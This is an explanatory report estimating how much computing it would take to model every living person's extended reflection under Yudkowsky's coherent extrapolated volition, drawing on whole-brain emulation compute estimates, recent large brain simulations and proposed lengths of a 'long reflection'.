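# The Computing Cost of Modelling How All Living Humans Would Reflect

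## What is extrapolated volition, and what would have to be computed?

Extrapolated volition is what a person would want if they knew more, had thought longer and were more like the person they wish to be. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on this rather than on what people ask for. He called the version for all of humanity coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. An AI would have to work out what humanity's extrapolated volition is before acting on it. Taken literally, this means modelling more than eight billion people through years of learning and reflection, and one can try to estimate how much computing that would take.

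Yudkowsky begins with a much smaller case, in which a man named Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Nobody needs a computer to work this out, since learning that one fact would hardly change Fred.

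Yudkowsky then asks Fred, here a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, what the code of a safe, well-meaning AI should look like. To answer this harder question, Fred would have to learn many background subjects, acquire new skills and answer moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky supposes that even a successful crash course would take years, and that different possible Freds would write different programs at the end of it. The extrapolation therefore has to follow a mind through a large part of a life, whereas for the earlier question it only had to replace one belief with another. Almost all the computation goes into cases like this harder one.

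### The clauses of CEV

Yudkowsky defines CEV in one long sentence, which he calls poetic, and then explains each clause. CEV is what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they would like to be, and "had grown up farther together". The rest of the sentence is about how to combine the results.

"Knew more", as in the case of the two boxes, means replacing a person's false beliefs with true ones and working out what they would then want.

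"Thought faster" covers conclusions that a person would reach with more time. For example, someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, see a simpler way and prefer it. Yudkowsky also uses the phrase for thinking smarter, which can go as far as giving a person's existing mental processes more computing power or more neurons. A modelled person whose mind grows in this way will probably need more computing per second than the original did.

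The clause about "the people we wished we were" deals with desires that a person would disown. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts others. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that his hope of one day becoming someone who hates nobody would deepen over the years. Yudkowsky would then leave the killing out of Fred's volition. This requires access to the workings of Fred's mind, because a model built only from what he says might well repeat his rationalisation.

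"Grown up farther together" requires extrapolating people together rather than each in isolation. People change one another's minds, and Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include the social forces that make them kinder. The computation would therefore have to model interactions between people, or use some substitute for them, rather than run eight billion separate calculations.

Under the remaining clauses, the AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree and leaves options open where the outcome is unpredictable. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%, so agreement is not decided by majority vote. People's extrapolated wishes also determine which of their desires count, and whether the procedure is rewritten or replaced altogether. Tallying eight billion finished answers presumably takes much less computation than producing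 them. The possibility of a rewrite makes the total harder to estimate, since a successor procedure could need far less computation or far more. Yudkowsky calls CEV an "initial dynamic", meaning the process that runs first, and an estimate can only cover that first run.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement in an online reference work on AI alignment, reduces the extrapolation of a single person to three directions: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge, with some gain in self-control. It includes everyone now alive, even very young children and uncontacted tribes, because people with different values might agree in advance on such a simple boundary. Animals and the dead are left out at first, but the living can bring them in if their own extrapolated volitions favour it. A commenter on the same page doubts that the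 boundary is so natural, since one could as easily argue for weighting people by their present influence or for including all humans who have ever lived. Including all past humans would multiply the number of minds by more than ten.

Arbital does not recommend CEV for anyone's first powerful AI because it considers the target too complicated to get right on the first attempt. Recent writers on alignment mostly treat CEV as a point of comparison. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes it as a precursor of its own approach, but does not assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent end point. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV requires solving "the whole extrapolation problem", and proposes starting from requirements such as accuracy and honesty, partly because developers can already check a system's accuracy and competence. Neither paper estimates how much computing the whole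 problem would take.

### How much modelling Yudkowsky asked for

In the 2004 document, Yudkowsky says he has in mind a detailed model of each individual mind to extrapolate what people would think if they knew more and thought faster. The result should approximate what would happen if someone inserted new knowledge into a person's mind, had the person think for a year, and saw what their opinion would be after fifty years of growing up.

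That answer gives the only durations in the document that one can use in an estimate. They total 51 years per person. Yudkowsky does not add them himself, and he gives them as examples of the sort of upgrade he means, so 51 years is a convenient figure with only a limited basis in the text.

He immediately qualifies this answer by saying that the model needs only "as much detail as necessary" to guess the effect of the upgrades. Many fine details of a person may only make the prediction vaguer, and others may never match the rest of humanity closely enough to affect the joint result. Asked elsewhere in the list whether a good enough model of a person would itself be a person, he replies that perfect modelling is impossible and that CEV does not require it. An approximate extrapolation might give 99% confidence that a perfect one would show between 78% and 82% of the population agreeing on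 some proposition. That could be enough for what he calls emergency first aid to civilisation.

His tenth answer describes a detailed attempt to extrapolate individual minds and their interactions because that attempt defines what he wants to approximate. The AI need not carry it out in full. He says that even very crude modelling of present-day people, from very little information, might predict some aspects of the result correctly.

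CEV, as its inventor described it, therefore does not require eight billion detailed simulations. Estimating how much computing those simulations would take is still useful, because anyone who proposes an approximation needs some reason to believe that its answers match those of the full calculation, which nobody has run. If the full calculation turned out to be feasible, there would be much less reason to worry about approximations.

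### Two readings of the task

What exactly is the expensive calculation? The documents support two answers.

On one reading, the AI runs modelled people forward in time. It starts with each person as they are now, gives them information, lets them think and talk with one another for a set number of years, and then records what they want. Yudkowsky's talk of thinking for a year and growing up for fifty fits this reading well.

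On the other reading, the AI computes the end point of an idealised reflection, a set of values that further reflection would no longer change. Arbital's wording is closer to this reading, because it refers to what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments and knew themselves perfectly. No simulated life, whether fifty or five thousand years long, would meet those conditions. Yudkowsky's own text also has a trace of this reading, where he describes asking a person who knows more what "wisdom" means, then asking the wiser person that results, and so on until the answers stop changing.

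There are good reasons to prefer the second reading as an account of what CEV is for. People in a simulated history could bully one another into agreement or damage their own judgement, and running the simulation for longer would not repair that. Arbital makes a similar point about real history when it rejects predicting what civilisation will think in a thousand years, because by then everyone might have tried to modify their own brains and accidentally blissed themselves out. A defender of the first reading can add rules against coercion or self-damage to the simulation, but choosing those rules requires a view of what good reflection looks like, which is part of what the extrapolation was supposed to determine.

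Nobody has written down the steps for the second reading. "Consider all the arguments" leaves open how many arguments there are and when to stop. The computation required might be tiny, if a superintelligent AI found a way to deduce the end point without following anyone's thoughts, or infinite, if the process never settles. Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) set out what he believed was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the family of proposals, including CEV, that tell an AI how to find out what to value instead of listing the values. But a precise definition would not remove the difficulty by itself, because one can define a quantity exactly, by describing a program that would output it,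 without having any practical way to run the program.

We can estimate how much computation the first reading needs because it specifies a starting state, a duration and a population. The estimate covers one particular procedure, so it doesn't set an upper or lower bound for the second reading. It does roughly indicate the scale of computation needed if the AI gets its answer by following people's reasoning as it unfolds.

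### Terms and units

There are two broad ways to model a person. A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the causal workings of a particular brain down to a chosen level of detail, which can be anything from groups of neurons to single molecules. A surrogate model imitates what a person says or chooses without reproducing the workings of the brain behind it, so it needs less computing. An example would be a chatbot trained on someone's letters.

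Full fidelity means carrying out the first reading without shortcuts, by emulating every living person individually for the whole period of reflection, in enough detail to preserve how that person would reflect.

Subjective time is the time that passes for the modelled person. A fast enough computer could simulate a subjective year in an afternoon of real time.

The usual unit of computing work is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers that may have fractional parts. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs per second. This report writes large numbers as powers of ten, so 10^18 is a 1 followed by eighteen zeros, and 10^19 is ten times as large.

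### The cost formula

The total cost of running everyone forward is

C = N × R × T × k

where C is the number of FLOP, N the number of people, R the FLOP needed per person per subjective second, T the subjective seconds each person spends reflecting, and k a multiplier for everything else.

The closest precedent is Nick Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), which asked whether a technologically mature civilisation would simulate its ancestors. According to PBS's *Are we living in someone else's fantasy?*, Bostrom assumed about 10^17 operations per second for a brain and about 100 billion people who have ever lived, and estimated roughly 10^36 calculations for the whole of human history. Those inputs give 10^36 only if the average life lasted about three years. With fifty-year lives, the total is about 1.6 × 10^37. The slip hardly matters for Bostrom's purpose, but it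 shows how little precision to expect from this kind of estimate.

N, the number of living people, is the factor that is easy to look up. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives the United Nations projection as 8.30 billion on 1 July 2026 and 8.34 billion on 1 January 2027. The projection comes from the 2024 edition of *World Population Prospects*, which the UN Population Division still lists as its flagship report. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for July 2026. The two July figures differ by about 1%, which is negligible here, so 8.3 billion is accurate enough.

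R depends on the level of detail, and published figures range over many powers of ten. R may also rise during the run if the modelled people gain the extra mental capacity that "thought faster" allows.

T depends on how long reflection has to last. T is measured in subjective seconds, so running the models faster doesn't change C. Computing 51 subjective years in one year takes 51 times the FLOP/s of computing them over 51 years, but the same total FLOP.

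The multiplier k covers the computation needed beyond a single run of the brains themselves. Modelled people need surroundings, bodies or a substitute for them, and a way to communicate with one another. The AI may also have to run everyone several times, since the same person might reach different conclusions in equally possible courses of reflection. A hundred complete runs would make k at least 100. The lowest value k can take at full fidelity is 1, which counts one run of the brains alone.

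With 8.3 billion people and 51 years each, N × T is about 1.3 × 10^19 subjective seconds. Every extra FLOP per second a brain model needs therefore adds at least 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP to the total.

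## How much computing does it take to model one human brain?

In the cost formula, R is the number of FLOP that one person's brain model needs for each subjective second. Most of the literature gives this figure in FLOP/s, which is the same number when the model runs in real time. Published estimates for one human brain range from about 10^12 to 10^43 FLOP/s, mainly because nobody yet knows how much of the brain's biology a model can leave out.

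### Counting the parts

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) worked out the best-known figures in *Whole Brain Emulation*, after a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. They count the parts of the brain that a model has to track, estimate the FLOP needed to update one part and the number of updates per second, and multiply these together. The model advances in small time steps, which must be shorter than its fastest process, so finer detail tends to mean more updates as well as more parts.

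The parts a model tracks depend on its level of detail. A coarse model might track only the average activity of groups of neurons. A spiking network tracks individual neurons, which send brief electrical pulses, or spikes, to one another through connections called synapses. An electrophysiological model divides each neuron into many small compartments and tracks the voltages, currents and ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through the cell membrane) in each one. The next level, the metabolome, adds the concentrations of about a hundred small chemicals in every compartment. Even more detailed models would add proteins and eventually individual molecules.

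| Level of detail | Parts | FLOP per part per update | Updates per second | Printed total (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| Spiking network | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments, 10 variables each | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | 10^18 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

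Sandberg and Bostrom place three more levels between the metabolome and single molecules, covering proteins and the complexes they form, at 10^26, 10^27 and 10^30 FLOP/s.

The spiking-network row gives a total of 10^18 FLOP/s, but its inputs multiply to 10^19. It lists 10^15 connections between 10^11 neurons, with each connection taking 10 FLOP to update and being updated 1,000 times per second, so the product is 10^15 × 10 × 10^3. Sandberg and Bostrom don't explain the difference, so it is probably a slip. The printed total would follow from 10^14 connections, which may well be the better count. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of synapses in the human brain at 100 trillion (10^14). So 10^18 is still a reasonable figure for this level.

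The electrophysiology row is ambiguous in a different way. It lists 1,000 FLOP "per ms per compartment" and a rate of 10,000 updates per second. If one update of one compartment takes 1,000 FLOP, the total is 10^22, as printed. If 1,000 FLOP covers a whole millisecond of updates, the total is 10^21. If each of the ten variables in a compartment takes 1,000 FLOP per update, the total is 10^23. The other rows in the table multiply out correctly.

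The metabolome figure is probably too high for a well-designed program, because it is based on updating every chemical in every compartment 10,000 times per second. Some chemicals change that quickly, such as the neurotransmitters that carry signals across a synapse, but many don't. Sandberg and Bostrom make this point about glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, whose calcium signals change over seconds and so need much less frequent updates. Updating the chemicals ten times per second would take 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the printed total.

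Sandberg and Bostrom describe their inputs as order-of-magnitude estimates and as quite debatable. A tenfold error mattered little to their forecast of when sufficiently powerful computers would exist, because they expected it to move the date by only about five years. But a tenfold error in R makes an estimate of the total computing required wrong by a factor of ten.

The earlier estimates they collect in an appendix vary just as widely. Ralph Merkle scaled up from the retina and got 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. Ray Kurzweil multiplied the number of neurons by the connections per neuron and the calculations per second at each connection, and got 2 × 10^16. Bostrom's own estimate of 10^17, which he used for his simulated ancestors, came from a similar calculation. The highest estimate, 10^28, came from Jack Tuszynski, who treated the protein units of microtubules, the tiny tubes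 that stiffen a cell, as switches that change state within nanoseconds. The estimates differ mostly because these writers disagreed about which parts of the brain do the computing.

### What would match human abilities

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives an estimate near the bottom of this range. Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which wanted to forecast when AI systems could do what people do. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the FLOP/s required.

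He gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which asks how many FLOP/s it takes to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform tasks as well as it does. He finds estimates of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. As a rough example, if a brain has 10^14 synapses, each receives about one spike per second, and each spike takes 10 FLOP to process, the total is 10^15 FLOP/s. A program that updated every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would need a thousand times as much.

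The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, such as the retina or some of the visual cortex, and scales up the computing they need to the whole brain. Carlsmith trusts this method less, because it is unclear what else the visual cortex does, and the retina may not resemble the rest of the brain. The limit method calculates a ceiling from the brain's energy budget and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. He thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed that ceiling, though he does not consider the argument conclusive. He also briefly discusses a communication method, which would infer the brain's computing capacity from how much information its parts can send one another, and hopes someone else will pursue it.

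Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He thinks there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. These are his personal levels of confidence. He points out that he isn't a neuroscientist, that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low numbers, and that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computing is enough than that it is necessary.

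Carlsmith asks how much computing it takes to match human performance on tasks, which a system can do without reproducing any particular person. Two judges can be equally good at weighing evidence and applying precedent and still disagree about whether punishment is ever good in itself. A computer with their abilities would pass Carlsmith's test whichever judge it agreed with, or if it agreed with neither, but extrapolating one judge's volition requires a model that would think further in the way that judge would.

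Reproducing a particular person may not take vastly more FLOP. If people differ mainly in which neurons connect and how strongly, a model of a particular judge would take no more computing to run than a model of a generic one, because the program does the same arithmetic on different numbers. The extra difficulty would be in measuring the judge's brain. But a model can perform tasks well without many of the brain's details, and some of those details may affect temperament, or how strongly someone reacts to an argument. If they do, Carlsmith's figure is too low for this purpose, and his evidence isn't enough to determine by how much.

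### Estimates from 2025

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) returns to the 2008 roadmap's question with seventeen more years of neuroscience. It works out two scenarios, which it calls highly simplified, instead of giving a single answer.

The simpler scenario uses the leaky integrate-and-fire model, in which each neuron adds up incoming current, gradually leaks it away, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. Each arriving spike produces a current that rises and fades in a fixed pattern. The more complex scenario divides every neuron into five compartments and calculates how ion channels open and close in each, using equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley derived from the squid's giant nerve fibre. It also lets synapses briefly weaken or strengthen after repeated use. Five compartments are probably enough to capture some of the processing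 in a neuron's branches, but the most detailed neuron models have hundreds or thousands.

A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 FLOP per simulated millisecond, so the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would alone need about 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. A single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neuron can take more than 1,000 FLOP per millisecond, which brings the total to about 10^17 FLOP/s. Synapses add to these totals, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that they often account for most of the computation.

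These per-unit figures help clarify the ambiguous electrophysiology row in the 2008 table. In their appendix, Sandberg and Bostrom multiply 10^11 neurons by 10^4 compartments each and by 1,200 FLOP for the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and get 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The 1,200 comes from a 2004 comparison of neuron models by Eugene Izhikevich, which Zanichelli and colleagues also cite for FLOP per millisecond. If 1,200 FLOP cover one millisecond of simulation, the total should be 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This suggests that the appendix figure is a thousand times too low and the 10^22 in the main table is about ten times too high.

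*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary of the full report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), gives about 10^19 FLOP/s for the whole human brain but does not specify which scenario this represents. The figure should be treated with some care because the summary and the full report differ on the mouse brain. The summary gives 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s, while a caption in the full report gives about 10^14.

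The two mouse figures probably differ because the lower one leaves out the synapses. According to the caption, modelling one mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s, so 70 million neurons need about 2 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. A mouse brain also has roughly 2 × 10^11 synapses, based on the density and volume in the web summary. Using a few FLOP to update each synapse every tenth of a millisecond would produce the higher figure. The same calculation for a human brain, with 10^14 synapses and 10 FLOP per update, gives 10^19 FLOP/s.

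If synapses account for most of the computation, much of it can be avoided. Most neurons are silent at any given moment, so a program can save computation by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this event-driven approach reduces the total by between "a couple" and "several" orders of magnitude. The savings are smaller when neurons fire often and have many connections. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are hard to simulate this way because their voltages change continuously, so in the more complex scenario only the synapses become event-driven.

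Most of the remaining computing for a human brain would go to the neurons. At 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s each, 86 billion neurons need about 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This assumes that a human neuron takes no more computing to model than a mouse neuron, which may be optimistic, since human neurons are larger. Still, based on this estimate, 10^18 FLOP/s seems a fair middle figure for models that follow individual neurons, though a careful program might need a tenth of that and a wasteful one ten times as much.

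### Large simulations so far

Nobody has emulated a human brain, but several groups have run networks with at least as many neurons as a human brain has. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of 86 billion spiking neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors, with brain scans used to set up the network. One second of brain time took about 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired around seven times per second on average, and almost two minutes when they fired around 30 times per second. Even at the lower firing rate, simulating 51 subjective years for one person would take more than 3,300 years.

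In 2026, Feng and colleagues simulated 100 trillion synapses, again with 86 billion neurons, on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulation sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of the nodes' theoretical peak, because much of the work is fetching data from memory and passing spikes between neurons. They don't state how much brain time the run covered, so it gives no direct value for R. The computation took about 2,900 seconds, or about 7 × 10^19 FLOP at that rate. This would match 10^18 FLOP per subjective second if the run covered about 70 seconds of brain time. If it covered less, the simulation used more FLOP per subjective second.

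The 2026 simulation uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, as does the simpler 2025 scenario. Feng and colleagues distributed the neurons according to the volume of grey matter in brain scans and took the strength of the links between regions from scans that trace bundles of nerve fibres. They then chose the individual synapses at random. The program saves memory by recreating a neuron's synapses from the same random seed each time the neuron fires, instead of storing them. This works only because the synapses are random and never change, so it would not work for a brain that learns or one whose synapses have to match a real person's.

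Simulations with more detailed neurons have so far had far fewer of them. In 2025, Rin Kuriyama and colleagues simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on the Fugaku supercomputer, with 9 million biophysically detailed neurons and 26 billion synapses. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated performance of 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for that run. A human brain has almost 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one at the same rate per neuron would take about 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and R would be higher still if the mouse simulation ran slower than real time. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* suggests using the mouse model to study how seizures spread or how brain waves shape attention. A model that resembles mouse cortex in general is enough for such studies, but an extrapolation needs a model of a particular person.

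The human-scale runs of 2024 and 2026 are therefore better evidence about computers than about emulation. The platform that Lu and colleagues used reached a correlation of more than 0.65 with activity in the corresponding real brain on a visual task. That is a respectable result for a model built from scans too coarse to show single synapses, but a network could respond to pictures much as someone's brain does and have none of their opinions. Zanichelli and colleagues require even a "minimal" brain emulation to follow an accurate map of the synapses, and neither human-scale run had one. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation "likely a few decades away".

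### Which level would reflection need?

Whether a model that needs little computing can replace one that needs a lot depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A system has scale separation if its large-scale behaviour is hardly affected by the details underneath. Computers have it, because someone can reproduce what a program does by tracking its ones and zeros, without calculating the electric currents in the chip. Turbulent fluids lack it, because small eddies soon affect large ones. If the brain has scale separation at some level of detail, a model at that level can ignore everything finer. If there is no such level, the kind of model they have in mind can never become an emulation.

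Some evidence counts against very coarse models. Experimenters have changed an animal's decision about what it sensed by stimulating a single neuron, so averaging over groups of neurons could lose something that matters. This doesn't show that a model has to include chemistry, because a spiking network also represents every neuron. The synapse would be the most convenient place to leave out chemical detail, since a simple rule for how strongly it passes on a signal might replace the molecular machinery.

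In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants thought emulation would require a model at levels 4 to 6 of the roadmap's list, which run from a spiking network to the metabolome. Two were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought early emulations might have to include protein complexes, but later ones could manage with spiking networks or electrophysiology once people understood the basics. John Fiala, who proposed the list of levels, thought that capturing a specific individual takes at least a spiking network, and that capturing all of the brain's computation probably takes the metabolome or something finer.

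I'd be cautious about treating this as an expert consensus.

The levels of detail given by the roadmap's thirteen named participants, several of whom were philosophers or economists, would require anywhere from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the necessary level of detail as a central unresolved question. They want to answer it by measuring everything possible about a worm, a fish larva or a fruit fly and finding out which details a model can omit. That should narrow the range, but a detail that makes no difference to a fly's grooming could still affect how a person's values develop.

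Sandberg and Bostrom rank success criteria for brain models by how faithful the model must be. A model that produces generic brain activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep, ranks near the bottom. A model with the full human range of behaviour and capacity to learn ranks higher, and an emulation of an individual ranks higher still. An individual emulation must have activity more similar to the original brain's than to any other brain's, and must keep most of the person's memories and skills.

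Modelling reflection requires at least this much, and arguably more. The criterion compares brains as they are now, so a model could be closer to Fred than to anyone else alive and still reach a different view from Fred's after decades of thought.

No model could predict exactly what a particular brain will do. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences at the start grow until two runs have nothing in common. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore propose a less strict standard, which the 2025 report describes as a "noise floor". The same brain responds a little differently each time to the same stimulus. If a model's errors are smaller than this natural variation, its behaviour is practically indistinguishable from something the original brain might have done, even if the brain would in fact have done something else.

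This test makes sense for short stretches of brain activity. In ZAPBench, one of the most advanced benchmarks that Zanichelli and colleagues discuss, models predict 30 seconds of activity in more than 70,000 neurons of a larval zebrafish. Experimenters can repeat such a trial and measure how much the fish's brain activity varies. But they can't rerun fifty years of a person's life, so nobody knows how large the noise floor is for a lifetime of reflection.

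Small errors can also add up over time, unlike noise. Suppose a model slightly overstates how much social approval strengthens a habit of thought. On any one day the error would be too small to distinguish from noise, but it would push in the same direction every day, and after fifty years the modelled person might be much more conformist than the original would have become.

### A model that cannot learn

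Neither of the 2025 scenarios includes long-term plasticity, the lasting changes in synapses that neuroscientists think underlie learning and memory. Zanichelli and colleagues say the resulting emulations are "not capable of forming new memories". The more complex scenario lets synapses change with use, but those changes fade within seconds. A Fred modelled this way could answer a question from what he already knew, but he couldn't remember the lessons of his crash course or grow up over fifty years.

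The 2025 figure of 10^19 FLOP/s is for a brain model without plasticity, so the model cannot learn from reflection as extrapolated volition requires. The 2026 simulation has the same limitation. Feng and colleagues left plasticity out because they consider the biological evidence too thin to set its parameters reliably across a whole brain.

Adding plasticity might not take much more computing. The simplest rules strengthen a synapse when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weaken it when it fires shortly after, which would take only a few extra operations per spike. Neurons also grow and retract branches over months, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect modelling this to take little computing compared with modelling the electrical activity. They think an emulation could ignore the birth of new neurons if it only had to run faithfully for a few days, but that reasoning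 doesn't extend to a run of fifty years.

The larger problem is that nobody knows the rules well enough. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* divides the task into scanning a particular brain and working out how neurons compute and change over time, and treats both as necessary. Simple timing rules fail to reproduce how real synapses respond to different firing rates and to bursts of spikes. Better models simulate the calcium that flows into the synapse, and the lasting changes involve chains of molecular reactions that unfold over hours or days. If a short formula can summarise all this, simulating a learning brain might take little more computing than simulating a static one. Otherwise, the model has to include chemistry or proteins in every synapse, and R moves towards 10^25 or 10^26, minus whatever computing a program can save by updating the slow reactions less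 often. This seems to be the best reason to take the high figures seriously.

Numerical precision could also matter. The 2025 estimates count operations on 16-bit numbers, which take less computing but are less precise. Very small changes to a synapse may be lost to rounding, and a person's development over fifty years consists largely of such changes. Storing the synapses more precisely would solve this but require some extra computing.

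### The values to use

Yudkowsky accepts that perfect simulation of a person is impossible, so an estimate for CEV should assume a simulation detailed enough that its errors would not change the conclusions people reach. Nobody knows how much detail that requires, so it makes sense to carry several values of R through the estimate.

The low value is 10^15 FLOP per subjective second. It matches both Carlsmith's best guess for task performance and the 2008 figure for groups of neurons, though the two rest on different reasoning. Using it means assuming that enough computing to match human abilities is also enough to model an individual's reflection. At this level, simulating a person's surroundings would also take a significant share of the computing. Sandberg and Bostrom put convincing surroundings for all the senses at several hundred trillion FLOP/s, which is a sizeable fraction of 10^15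 but negligible next to 10^18.

The reference value is 10^18, the printed figure for a spiking network. A spiking network is the coarsest level of model that Fiala thought could capture a specific individual. The value lies between the event-driven and conventional estimates derived from the 2025 figures. It includes nothing for long-term learning beyond what a simple rule would add, so it is more likely to be too low than too high.

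The high values are 10^22 for electrophysiology and 10^25 for the metabolome. Both may overstate the computing needed at their level, but they cover the more demanding part of the range that the workshop participants favoured.

The highest figure is 10^43, for a model that follows every molecule. Simulations of individual atoms usually cover nanoseconds, or a few microseconds at best, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider it infeasible to simulate even one neuron at that level for any useful length of time. The 10^43 figure would be relevant only if the brain had no scale separation above the molecular level.

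## How long would people reflect, and what does it cost for everyone?

The formula for total compute also needs a value for T, the subjective time each person spends reflecting. Yudkowsky's examples add up to 51 years. Writers on a related idea, the "long reflection", have suggested anything from centuries to millions of years. Total compute is proportional to T, so this disagreement affects it about as much as the disagreement over how much detail a brain model needs. At the reference value of 10^18 FLOP per subjective second, each extra year of reflection for 8.3 billion people adds 2.6 × 10^35 FLOP.

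### Subjective time and outside time

At the reference value of R, the run takes 1.3 × 10^37 FLOP at any speed, because a speed-up raises the rate of work and shortens the run by the same factor. If the modelled people live in real time, the machine must perform 8.3 × 10^27 FLOP/s for 51 years. A machine that performed 1.5 × 10^32 FLOP/s would finish in a day, and one that performed 8.3 × 10^26 FLOP/s would take 510 years. The same rule applies to the modelled people's surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that if an emulation runs slowly, its environment can slow down with it and needs proportionally fewer FLOP/s.

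Real computers follow this rule only roughly. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a simulation of 22 million neurons whose speed rose in proportion to the number of processors up to 4,096, but which had 23% overhead at 8,192. They identify communication between processors as the main bottleneck in such programs. Waiting for messages adds no arithmetic, so C stays the same, but a fast run needs a somewhat larger machine than simple division gives. At very high speed-ups, the time signals take to cross the machine also limits speed.

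### Proposed lengths of reflection

The philosopher William MacAskill described the long reflection in a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*. Humanity would first reduce its risk of extinction to almost nothing, then put off settling the stars or committing to any one kind of civilisation while it worked out what is actually valuable. He suggested this could take tens of thousands of years, with perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute eight months later, *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*, he suggested perhaps a million years.

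The EA Forum's wiki entry *Long reflection* collects other writers' figures for how long the reflection would last. Toby Ord proposes centuries or more in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Hilary Greaves and colleagues say perhaps tens of thousands of years in a 2019 research agenda, and Wei Dai, also in 2019, says thousands or millions of years.

MacAskill justifies his figures by comparing the delay with the time humanity may have left, not by estimating how long people would need to reach an answer. He told 80,000 Hours that 10,000 years is practically nothing if civilisation could last for billions of years, and he defends the million years by pointing out that the Earth has half a billion to a billion years left. This is a reasonable way to decide how long a civilisation can wait, but an AI that computes the reflection needs more FLOP for every subjective year, however much time humanity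 has. A million years takes almost 20,000 times as much computing as 51 years. Ord does offer a precedent for his centuries. He compares the long reflection to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects in many fields ran for several hundred years.

The long reflection also differs from CEV in who does the reflecting. Over 10,000 years of real history, people would die and leave their arguments to their descendants, so nobody would reflect for longer than a lifetime. CEV extrapolates people alive now. To run it for 10,000 years, the AI would have to keep modelling the same minds throughout or model their descendants. Nobody has lived much past 120, so there is no evidence of what a human mind would be like with a thousand years of memories. If the AI modelled descendants, N could rise or fall during the run, and the result would be the wishes of people who don't yet exist.

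Even 51 years would take a person who is 70 today to 121, so the models of older people would have to stop ageing. Children, by contrast, would spend much of the time growing up. Yudkowsky mentions possibly requiring a six-year-old to grow into an 18-year-old before deciding where to go from there. This would add little to the total computation, since even giving everyone alive, including adults, an extra 18 years would raise it by only about a third.

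Critics of the long reflection, including Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson, object that it cannot come before the big decisions it is supposed to inform. According to the EA Forum entry, they argue that removing nearly all existential risk would itself require large and irreversible choices about matters such as global governance and space colonisation. A computed reflection partly avoids this objection, because the outside world only has to stay safe while the machine runs. But fitting 10,000 subjective years into one outside year would take 8.3 × 10^31 FLOP/s at the reference value of R, and building a machine that large might well be one of the irreversible choices.

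### Would people's views settle?

Nobody knows when people's views would stop changing, or whether they ever would. In the Future of Life Institute interview, MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with a vast amount of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. If they didn't, he would be more doubtful that one exists. He told 80,000 Hours that some fundamental questions might never be resolved, in which case different parts of civilisation could pursue different values as a compromise.

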